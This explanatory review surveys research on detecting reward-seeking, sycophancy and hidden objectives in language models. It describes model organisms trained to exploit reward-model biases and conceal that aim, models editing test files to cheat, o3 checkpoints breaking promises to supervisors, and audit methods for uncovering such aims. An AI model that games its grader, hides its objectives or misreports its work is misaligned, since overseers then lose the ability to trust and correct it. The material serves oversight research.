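Activations can contain information that a model's text omits. For Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues cite an activation monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Being aware of a grader isn't the same as exploiting it, and a monitor that detects either one may miss the other.

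Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, built a detector for sycophancy. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a neutral response to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic each time, and three times to be less sycophantic each time. They ran all seven versions through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features. They kept a feature if its average strength never fell at any step from the neutral response to the most sycophantic one, or at any step from the neutral response to the least sycophantic one.

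They then trained linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the features, to label a response as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting the user's view. To test these on new kinds of prompt, they wrote three more sets of prompts about policy outside the United States, office situations and culture.

| Detector | Original prompts | Non-US policy | Office | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on selected features | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
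| Classifier on all features | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, with examples | 54.8% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 86.8% |

The two classifiers tied on the original prompts, and only testing on new topics revealed that one had partly learned the topic instead of the behaviour. An investigator who tests a detector only on held-out examples from its own training set would miss this. Scores on the new sets move in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests around 60 responses per set, so small differences mean little.

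The comparison is not entirely fair to the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the responses from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy), the ones meant to be neutral averaged +6. A judge that calls those responses sycophantic may be right, but that answer counts as an error. If the three classes are equally common, a judge that called every response labelled neutral sycophantic could score at most 67%.

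The sycophantic examples were also deliberately exaggerated, and they all came from one small model. Overt flattery and positive sentiment rose steeply from level to level, while subtler signs rose less. The detector could therefore catch gushing praise but miss a calm, well-argued endorsement of a false claim. The new prompts covered different topics, but the same model wrote the responses under the same kind of instruction. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on a model trained with RLHF, which is a reason to expect worse results on sycophancy that a model wasn't instructed to produce.

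### Lie detectors for preference labels

Developers can also use an activation detector before training to decide which responses need a more careful rater. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. The responses come from a dataset in which an assistant knows something sensitive and can either disclose it or mislead the user. In one case, an activist asks how a protest is shaping up, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against.

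A linear detector reads the activations at the end of each response. Responses it flags as deceptive go to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. The researchers simulated both labellers, who prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but a flagged lie only 12% of the time.

With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of final responses that were deceptive and escaped detection fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This share also falls if a model tells lies that are easier to detect, so it doesn't measure honesty alone. The study used only one run at the largest size, but the downward trend was clear without it.

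The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar text. When trained on other models' responses and tested on those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest settings. Detectors that used Qwen models' activations and were trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged over 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies. A cheaper variant, which gives every flagged response a low reward, produced about as little undetected deception as the original, even with many false alarms, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on the models' other abilities.

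Some policies also learned stylistic shortcuts. Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". The Llama models had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. Many of the formulaic Qwen responses were truthful, so a lie detector should not flag them. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who found the pattern by having GPT-4o read batches of responses, suggest that the phrasing earned high rewards whatever the content. Scoring the same responses with and without the opening would test this explanation.

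### Why most alarms can be false

Half the responses in a benchmark may be exploits, but in ordinary use the share is usually far lower. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught about 89% of the exploits in RH-Detect and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean responses. If those rates held elsewhere, it would produce these results on 10,000 responses:

| Share that are exploits | Exploits caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
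|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,450 | 110 | 2% |
| 10% | 890 | 198 | 18% |
| 1% | 89 | 218 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 220 | 96% |

If 1% of 10,000 responses are exploits, there are 100 exploits and 9,900 clean responses. The detector catches 89 of the exploits but also flags 2.2% of the clean responses, or 218, so false alarms outnumber correct detections by more than two to one. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are now far more clean responses for it to flag by mistake.

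Lie detectors can also produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' main tests, every comparison contained one lie and one truthful response, and most detectors wrongly flagged under 3% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies. If only 1% of responses were lies, a 3% false-alarm rate would make 77% of the alarms false. The Qwen-based detectors trained on a different dataset had a 30% false-alarm rate, which would make 97% of the alarms false under the same assumption.

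An investigator can still estimate how common exploitation is. If a detector catches a share $r$ of exploits, wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean responses and flags a share $q$ overall, the estimated share of exploits is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

In the 1% example, $q$ is 3.07%, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if the false-alarm rate $f$ on this kind of response were actually 3% instead of 2.2%, the same $q$ would mean that fewer than one response in a thousand was an exploit. The investigator therefore has to measure $f$ on clean responses of the same kind.

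Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but misses more exploits. A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would leave about 79 real alarms and 5 false ones in the 1% example. Two language models reading the same transcript are unlikely to be that independent. For suspected sycophancy, a better second check is to rerun each flagged prompt with the user's view removed and then reversed, because this tests the model's behaviour instead of getting a second reading of the same text.

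## How to test whether a model aims at the score itself

Rerunning a prompt without the user's opinion can show that a model deferred to the user, but not whether it did so out of habit or because it believes raters like deference. Both causes produce the same response on most prompts.

To tell whether a model aims at the score or has only learned particular habits, researchers can check whether it takes up a rater preference that it was never rewarded for serving. This matters because developers can train away a habit once they know about it, but a model that aims at the score could start exploiting the next bias it learns of.

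This test is hard to run on real models because nobody has a full record of what their training rewarded. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built a model for which they had such a record.

### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and invented 52 biases of reward models. The fictional reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it ruins the dish, and penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.

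Another model wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. The documents stressed that users don't share the biases, so Haiku would have no reason to think that adding chocolate would please a user. The researchers trained Haiku on the documents and then tested it with multiple-choice questions about them. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 90%, up from 42% before the training.

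Two further stages taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases. In the first, the researchers told the model to maximise its reward-model score and plan its response in a hidden scratchpad, then trained it on the responses with the instructions and planning removed. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for each of the 47 biases it exploited and for concealing why it did so.

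The researchers held out the other five biases. The fictional reward models give higher scores to Spanish responses that include a colour word, Chinese responses that include a compliment, poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task, and discussions of law followed by a reminder to call 911. They give lower scores to responses that mention climate change. Before training on the example responses, the researchers removed any that a classifier judged one of these five biases could have applied to.

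### Results on the held-out biases

Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited each bias when it had the chance:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{responses where the bias is applied}}{\text{responses where the bias is applicable}}.$$

If 200 of 1,000 responses contain a recipe and 70 of those recipes include chocolate, the rate is 35%. The original Haiku also puts chocolate in some recipes, so only a change in the rate is informative.

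| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points. Learning about the biases had little effect on its own. Once the model had practised exploiting 47 of them, it also exploited the other five more often. The average rate for those five rose more than the rate for the 47, but the two averages cover different behaviours, and adding a rhyme to a poem may be easier than some of the coding habits among the 47.

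Marks and colleagues call this aim reward-model sycophancy, meaning that a model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally. It also allows for other, conflicting objectives, which matters because the model they studied exploited the held-out biases in fewer than half of the cases where it could have.

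### A new bias in a news article

In its summary of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic argues that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. But the same fictional Oxford study also lists them all, so the model could have learned to do what that study lists without any broader tendency to please reward models.

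A second test helps to separate these explanations. The model reads several news articles, one of which reports a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for unnecessary code blocks. The model then answers a question about a different article. In one example, the question was about solar panels, and the model put efficiency figures in an unnecessary code block. The test used 14 such preferences, none of them from the original 52. Some came in opposing pairs, such as preferences for and against bulleted lists, so a model that always writes lists couldn't do well on both.

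A model might also adopt any preference it has just read about. To control for this, the researchers attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and people learning English. The score is the exploitation rate when the article is about reward models, minus the average rate when it is about these four groups. For example, a hypothetical model that uses code blocks 30% of the time after the article about reward models and 18% of the time after the others would score 12 points. Marks and colleagues also attributed the preferences to chatbot users, but left those results out of the control average because a chatbot should give users' preferences special weight.

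Together, the two tests distinguish four things the model might have learned. "Yes" means the model exploits the bias more often than the original model did.

| What the model learned to do | Held-out bias from the study | New bias of reward models | Same bias, attributed to mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat rewarded habits | No | No | No |
| Do what the fictional study lists | Yes | No | No |
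| Adopt any preference it reads about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do what reward models like | Yes | Yes | No |

The score was near zero for the original Haiku and after training on the documents, then rose during the two later stages. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a total rise of 11 percentage points. This supports the last row, although the effect is smaller than the 28-point rise on the held-out biases.

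### Training without the documents

A model taught 47 strange behaviours might become strange in general. To check this, Marks and colleagues repeated the later training on a copy of Haiku that had never seen the documents. Its exploitation of the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%. When they repeated the comparison with two other sets of five held-out biases, exploitation rose in the model that had seen the documents and fell in the one that hadn't. Most of the spread to held-out biases therefore depended on what the documents taught.

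Two things complicate this comparison. The copy without the documents also learned the trained biases less well, so it had less to generalise from. And when the researchers checked the training examples by hand, they found that the filter had missed a few that exploited held-out biases. The documents might have helped the main model learn from those examples.

They therefore ran another version that skipped the examples and went straight from the documents to reinforcement learning. Exploitation of held-out biases and the news-article score both still rose, so the stray examples weren't necessary for either increase. But nobody filtered the responses in this stage, so if a response exploited both a trained bias and a held-out one, the reward for the first would reinforce both. Marks and colleagues think that if the two kinds of exploitation did tend to occur together, the most likely reason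 is a shared tendency to please reward models, since most documents discuss only one bias. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The news-article result is harder to explain. The score also rose in the runs without the documents, though by less on average, so the documents account for only part of the 11 points. Marks and colleagues suggest that heavy training had degraded the model's answers, but admit that this doesn't explain why the model followed reward models more than mathematicians. The training to conceal the aim, which included many questions about the model's motives, may have made the model more responsive to any mention of reward models.

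### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, using the same documents but replacing reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each prompt, the model wrote four responses under instructions to maximise its reward-model score and two without them. They counted the biases each response exploited, then paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They left out data in which any of the five held-out biases applied.

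To measure the effect of training, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five trained and five held out. They chose requests where exploiting the bias would be plainly inappropriate, such as one for a French onion soup recipe. DPO increased exploitation of both groups. Training only on the high-scoring responses increased exploitation of the trained biases, but reduced exploitation of the held-out biases to below its level after the earlier training on documents.

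Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter was to blame, because it may have missed some responses that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. A model that imitates such responses learns not to exploit the bias. DPO trains a model on the difference between two responses, so if neither exploits the held-out bias, the model learns nothing about it from that pair. This explanation is reasonable but untested. Imitation doesn't always have this effect, since training on examples in the original experiment raised the rate of exploiting held-out biases from 20% to 34%.

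Llama did much worse on the news-article test, where it followed new biases of reward models only slightly more often than those of the control groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised the aim of pleasing reward models. The results on held-out biases alone don't support so strong a conclusion, because a model that had learned to follow the biases listed in the fictional study would have produced the same results.

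### How realistic the model is

Marks and colleagues chose this aim because they think ordinary training could produce it. If a model knows from earlier training that the score it is being trained on has systematic errors, it may learn to aim at the score itself, even though it understands that the developer wanted something else. Models probably have some of this knowledge, since research on sycophancy and length bias is public. Sheshadri and colleagues add that frontier models are already known to exploit reward models' biases.

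The main objection is that the researchers supplied almost everything the model needed. The biases were fictional, and half a million documents explained them. A real model would have to piece together its raters' biases from scattered and conflicting sources. The documents also discussed aiming at the score, and the fictional world included AI models that exploited the biases, so Haiku may partly have been imitating those models. The example responses came from a model that was explicitly told to maximise its score.

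The reward was also artificial, because it counted exploited biases and included no real reward model. Real reward models penalise these behaviours. In ordinary training, a response full of irrelevant chocolate would lose points for quality. Marks and colleagues accept that real aims probably arise from a mixture of training data that may never state those aims.

The experiment is good evidence that training can give a model such an aim and that a held-out bias can reveal it, but it provides almost no evidence about how often ordinary training produces one. To find that out, researchers have to test models that nobody taught to please a grader.

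### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a test for such models. They also train models on synthetic documents, but their documents describe only what a grader prefers, never how AI models behave, so the models can't simply imitate behavior they have read about. The preferences are neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

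Teaching a model one belief about what graders like isn't enough to show whether it aims at the score itself. If the model learns that graders like double quotes and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early experiment, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required a particular coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

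They therefore set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ while users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(\text{grader prefers }f,\ \text{users oppose it})-R(\text{users prefer }f,\ \text{grader opposes it}).$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The opposing party can also be OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

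To validate the test, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b did too, so an investigator should compare a model with the version it was trained from instead of treating any positive gap as proof.

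A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one choice of style, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain the increase.

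### Evidence from o3's training

The best evidence that a model can develop this aim without anyone instilling it comes from the training of OpenAI's o3. Højmark and colleagues applied their test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, but they should have grown too if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some longer ones.

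The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this task, the model can't finish its work without a restricted tool, and it has to promise a supervisor that it won't use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
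| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. One would expect this if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, although the experiment doesn't test that directly. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

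These results come from one training run of an old model. OpenAI has found that newer models also reasoned more about grading and oversight as training progressed, but a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, classifies this as evidence of grader awareness, not a direct measurement of reward-seeking.

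The o3 checkpoints also hadn't been through pre-release safety training. The LessWrong post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that the released o3 scored lower than two of the checkpoints. One commenter suggests that safety training either removes the tendency or masks it, and that more reinforcement learning could bring it back.

A low result on the contrastive test is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues often found that a model could state the new belief when asked but didn't recall it while working on a task. They had to adjust their training method repeatedly before the beliefs affected behaviour. An investigator who finds no gap should therefore check whether the model's reasoning ever mentions the instilled preference, and repeat the training with the same documents on a model known to favour its grader. More capable models might also detect that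 training has altered their beliefs.

### Habits in everyday use

Even if a model sides with its grader in these tests, its annoying behavior in ordinary use may still be habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, another LessWrong post, contrasts "reward-instilled reflexes" with "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that everyday problems look like reflexes. The post's main evidence is that these problems persist when they no longer serve a purpose. For example, Claude Opus keeps producing work that only appears successful even after a user gets it to acknowledge that the user dislikes such work.

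In the comments, one of the researchers behind the contrastive test objects that evidence from many models now points to adaptation to the grader. The post's author replies that they already accept this. They still disagree about how much of the behaviour users see is explained by this adaptation. Another commenter proposes a spectrum in which a model may chase the score when it can guess what the grader wants, and otherwise do what the user asked because that is the safest way to score well.

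If a model keeps doing something after a user complains about it, that is good evidence that the model isn't trying to please that user. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't aiming at the score, because the model could believe that its grader likes what the user dislikes. The contrastive test could help if researchers applied it to flattery or formatting in ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues used an automatic code grader and mostly short programming tasks, so their results don't show whether models pursue the approval of the raters who score conversations.

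## How to audit a finished model that does not disclose its aim

The contrastive test measures whether a model favours its grader, so an investigator has to suspect that aim before running it. An investigator without a specific suspicion needs an alignment audit, a systematic investigation into whether a model has undesired aims or behaviours. Asking the model about its aims is rarely enough. A model that picked up a habit from thousands of ratings may be unable to describe it, and a model can also learn not to disclose its aims. Researchers who test audit methods assume this second, harder case and train their test models not to disclose their aims.

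### The steps of an audit

An audit for the effects of rater bias can go through five steps:

1. Collect odd behaviours. The investigator talks to the model about many subjects, in several languages and formats, and writes down whatever doesn't serve the user, such as a film recommendation at the end of an answer about chemistry. If the starting model is available, its answers to the same prompts show which oddities are older than the preference training.
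2. Form a hypothesis about a common cause. The model may have copied the behaviours from example responses, raters may have rewarded each one separately, or all of them may serve a single aim.
3. Search the training data for examples of the behaviours and for texts that describe them. If the data contain no examples of a behaviour, the model can't simply have copied it.
4. Inspect internal features. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator can list the features that are active when an odd behaviour occurs, then read the training texts that activate each feature most strongly.
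5. Test the hypothesis on new cases. An explanation may fit every behaviour on the list only because the investigator wrote it to fit, so it should also predict a behaviour that nobody has looked for yet.

The order is looser in practice, because a feature often suggests what to search for in the data.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

Marks and colleagues ran a blind game to test whether auditors could uncover a model's undisclosed aim. They used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to please reward models. The four auditing teams, who did not know that aim, had about a day to look for anything concerning. The organisers would then name one behaviour and give the teams about two more days to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause.

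The chosen behaviour was ending a poem with a stanza about the poem itself. This was one of the five held-out biases, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify at least 47 of the 52 biases (more than 90%).

Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, which included about 70,000 example conversations, about 10,000 high-scoring responses from reinforcement learning, and 4.5 million pretraining texts. About 450 of the pretraining texts, or one in 10,000, came from the fictional documents that describe the biases. An auditor would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen pretraining texts to have a 95% chance of finding one. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its responses.

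| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, then a feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Responses from the model, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find them | over 14 | over 70 |

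Timing stopped when a team discovered that the model knew about the biases. The team could then easily compile the full list by searching the data or asking the model.

One researcher solved the audit for Team 1, knowing only that the model might behave in concerning ways. The researcher ran the model on a sentence stating this and inspected the features that were active at the full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model biases, and the training texts that activated it led to the fictional documents. Starting from the last word of the sentence instead of the full stop would have been much quicker.

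Those 90 minutes probably overstate the method's speed. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. A member in New York found the documents before most of the California-based team was awake, so the organisers split the team into those who had seen the solution (Team 1) and those who hadn't (Team 2). Team 1's time is therefore the best result from a larger group.

Team 2 began by cataloguing odd behaviours. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, then looked at features with similar effects on the model. One of these led the team to 44 example conversations from which the organisers had forgotten to remove the model's planning notes. The notes helped the team find and confirm more behaviours. When the team ran the model on a list of everything it had found, the eighth most active feature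 was one for reward-model biases.

Team 3 used prefilling, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the model's response and lets the model continue. In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed repeated mentions of reward models and of an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for those terms when it found one of the documents through a keyword search for two invented names from a training conversation. This shortcut relied on language models' tendency to reuse the same few fictional names, so it is unlikely to exist in a real audit.

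The teams also followed false leads. Two teams investigated why the model treated 2025 as the current year, which was a side effect of the fictional documents. Some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting, but it inserted them only to exploit two more of the 52 biases.

### Why the fourth team failed

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause, though it came close. When the team had the model rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. The team could also have got the solution from the model, which would describe the Oxford study and all 52 biases to anyone who knew to ask about that study.

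Marks and colleagues think Team 4 had too many possible explanations to search through. For example, it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each strange behaviour into the model directly. With the training data, the team could have ruled out many such explanations, because the data looked like ordinary conversations and contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

Team 3 never used its access to the weights, so the data probably made the difference between it and Team 4. But the teams also varied in size and experience, and four teams are too few to separate these influences.

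It is also unclear how useful pretraining data would be in a real audit, because there may be no documents that spell out the model's aim. An investigator who suspects rater bias would gain more from the preference data and the reward model, neither of which was part of the game. The investigator can use the reward model to check whether each odd behaviour raises the score.

### Eight techniques on the same model

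After the game, Marks and colleagues tried eight techniques on the model, this time knowing the answer.

| Technique | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Data | Worked for general terms about AI behaviour, usually failed for specific biases |
| Semantic search | Data | Often worked for descriptions of a bias, usually failed for examples of it |
| Prefilling | Messages | 11% of responses mentioned reward models or RLHF |
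| Sampling text outside the assistant's role | Messages | 1.2% or 11.4% of samples gave away information about the biases, depending on the method |
| Inspecting active features | Weights and data | Found bias features from descriptions and from examples |
| Ranking features by their effect on a response | Weights, data and an example of the behaviour | Found bias features, but only with unusual settings |
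| Inspecting features tied to the assistant's role | Weights and data | Two of the 83 features found were about the biases |
| Adding noise to activations | Weights | Under 1% of responses gave away the aim |

Some methods sample text outside the assistant's role, since a language model can write in many voices. Training that stops the assistant from disclosing something may not affect what the model writes when it plays the user or continues an ordinary piece of prose. Information about the biases appeared in 0.2% of conversations when the model answered as the assistant and 1.2% when it wrote the user's messages. The rate was 11.4% when it continued prose about the assistant.

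These rates are probably higher than for most models, because Haiku could repeat content from the fictional documents. It mentioned the biases in 2.4% of samples even when the prompt was empty.

The comparison also depends on hindsight. Marks and colleagues knew which words to search for, and they caution that a blind auditor might not have thought of the same queries.

### Where simple search matched the sparse autoencoder

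Semantic search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the texts closest to a query. Marks and colleagues used a small open model for this and searched with the sentence that had led Team 1 to its feature. One of the fictional documents was the 20th closest match, so a reader could have found it in minutes without access to the audited model.

The feature may therefore have responded only to the topic of the sentence, AI systems that misbehave, which is also the topic of the documents. If so, Team 1's success doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder uncovered knowledge the model was concealing.

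Semantic search and the sparse autoencoder gave different results when the auditor had only an example of the behaviour. A recipe with misplaced chocolate resembles other recipes, so semantic search returns texts about cooking. The sparse autoencoder still surfaced features for reward-model biases, because it is based on the model's own activations and the model had learned to associate such recipes with training text about those biases. Being able to work from an example is more useful, because an investigator usually starts with examples and no explanation.

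The features were active even when no bias was relevant to the conversation. Marks and colleagues took 100 ordinary conversations and kept the features that were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Two of the 83 remaining features concerned reward-model biases, and an auditor could read all 83 in an afternoon. However, the researchers admit that they thought of looking there only after they had seen one of the bias features at that position.

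A feature can be active without influencing the behaviour. To test its influence, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature and measure how much this changes the likelihood of a particular response. In this model, changing the bias features had large effects on the responses, but strengthening a feature often made the biased response less likely. Marks and colleagues couldn't explain this. They got a useful ranking by ignoring the direction of the effect and making very large changes to the features, but they don't know whether the same settings would work on another model.

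Anthropic researchers later examined the same model with circuit tracing, which follows how features influence each other as the model produces a response. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that the mechanisms behind the hidden aim were embedded in the model's representation of the assistant persona. This fits the finding that bias features appeared at the start of almost every assistant turn.

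### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues tried several of these techniques on their Llama version of the model. None of the conversation-based methods worked. An automated interrogator got almost no disclosures in 100 attempts, even when it knew the secret and could write the start of the model's responses. Having the model write the user's messages or prose about the assistant, which had worked on Haiku, also revealed almost nothing. Both methods had worked on Llama before it was trained against disclosure, so their success on Haiku may be due more to weaker training of this kind than to the robustness of the methods.

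A sparse autoencoder was more promising. The one for Haiku was trained partly on the fictional documents, so it had a good chance of developing features for the biases. For Llama, the researchers used one that the interpretability company Goodfire had already trained on the ordinary Llama model. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

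One of these, number 30277, was active at the exact words where the model exploited a bias, including unneeded decimal places, populations in brackets, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It was also active where the fictional documents mentioned the Oxford study or described a bias.

Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model had developed one mechanism linking all these behaviours. That is plausible, but in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. Some of the exploited biases add numbers or scientific details, which might activate the feature even without a shared mechanism. The biases involving films and voting are harder to explain this way. Running the original Llama on the same responses would show how much of the feature's activity comes from the text alone.

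The researchers already knew the biases when they picked this feature. An auditor who didn't know them might well have skipped a feature associated with chemistry terms, and nobody has run an auditing game on this model to test this. The feature also doesn't establish what the model is aiming at, since it could represent "things the Oxford study lists" just as well as "things reward models like".

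### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many odd behaviours are too rare to turn up in conversation. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces of them by comparing the finished model with the version before fine-tuning. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. For a token $v$ after a piece of text $c$, the method calculates

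$$\Delta_v(c)=\ell^{\text{new}}_v(c)-\ell^{\text{old}}_v(c),$$

where $\ell^{\text{old}}$ and $\ell^{\text{new}}$ are the logits before and after fine-tuning.

The method runs both models on the same ordinary web pages, which need not be related to the fine-tuning. With the recommended settings, it takes the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 positions they were recorded at.

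If fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in the middle of an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in 100,000, the word will still almost never appear in the model's responses. But its logit has risen by about 2.3 relative to the other tokens, and if this happens at thousands of positions, the word moves to the top of the list of tokens ranked by logit increase.

Kocher and colleagues applied this to the Llama replication. The top four tokens were variants of "AI", and the fifth was "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. "Chocolate", "atomic" and "decimal" were all in the top 12. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual text as input instead, colour words appeared, which match the held-out bias towards colours in Spanish responses.

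Such a list would have been useful to Team 4, but it gives subjects, not behaviours. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask for some Kotlin code, but not what would be odd about it. Kocher and colleagues also already knew the biases when they matched the words to them, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a bias about urging users to follow technological progress. The words may also come from training on the fictional documents rather than from the habit of exploiting the biases. Testing a version of the model trained on the documents but not to exploit the biases would show how much of the list comes from the documents alone.

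In a more controlled test, researchers fine-tuned models on a single subject and asked an auditing agent to identify it. The agent gave better answers with tokens from Diff Mining than with tokens from an earlier method, even when unrelated text made up two-thirds of the fine-tuning data.

To look for the effects of rater bias, an investigator would compare the next-token scores (logits) of the finished model with those of the checkpoint from just before preference training. Emojis, bold markers, stock praise and apologies should all show up in this comparison. Agreement with a mistaken user might not, because few words are specific to it. The method requires access to both versions of the model and their full logits, which outsiders rarely have.

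### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

The auditing game and the work that followed it rely on one hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Biased raters could encourage several of these: flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, building an emotional bond, and presenting code that only passes the tests as a finished solution. Four models learned each behaviour, two from documents describing it and two from example conversations. In each pair, one model had stronger training against disclosure.

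The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it named up to ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of them matched the real one. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 configurations, so each configuration's overall success rate is based on 896 audits.

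| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages, with inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a second model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
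| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a text instead of answering in a chat. The second model writes many varied inputs for the technique, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read the model's activations fell between these extremes, and their effect depended heavily on how the model had been trained. With the weaker training against disclosure, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but barely changed the rate on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

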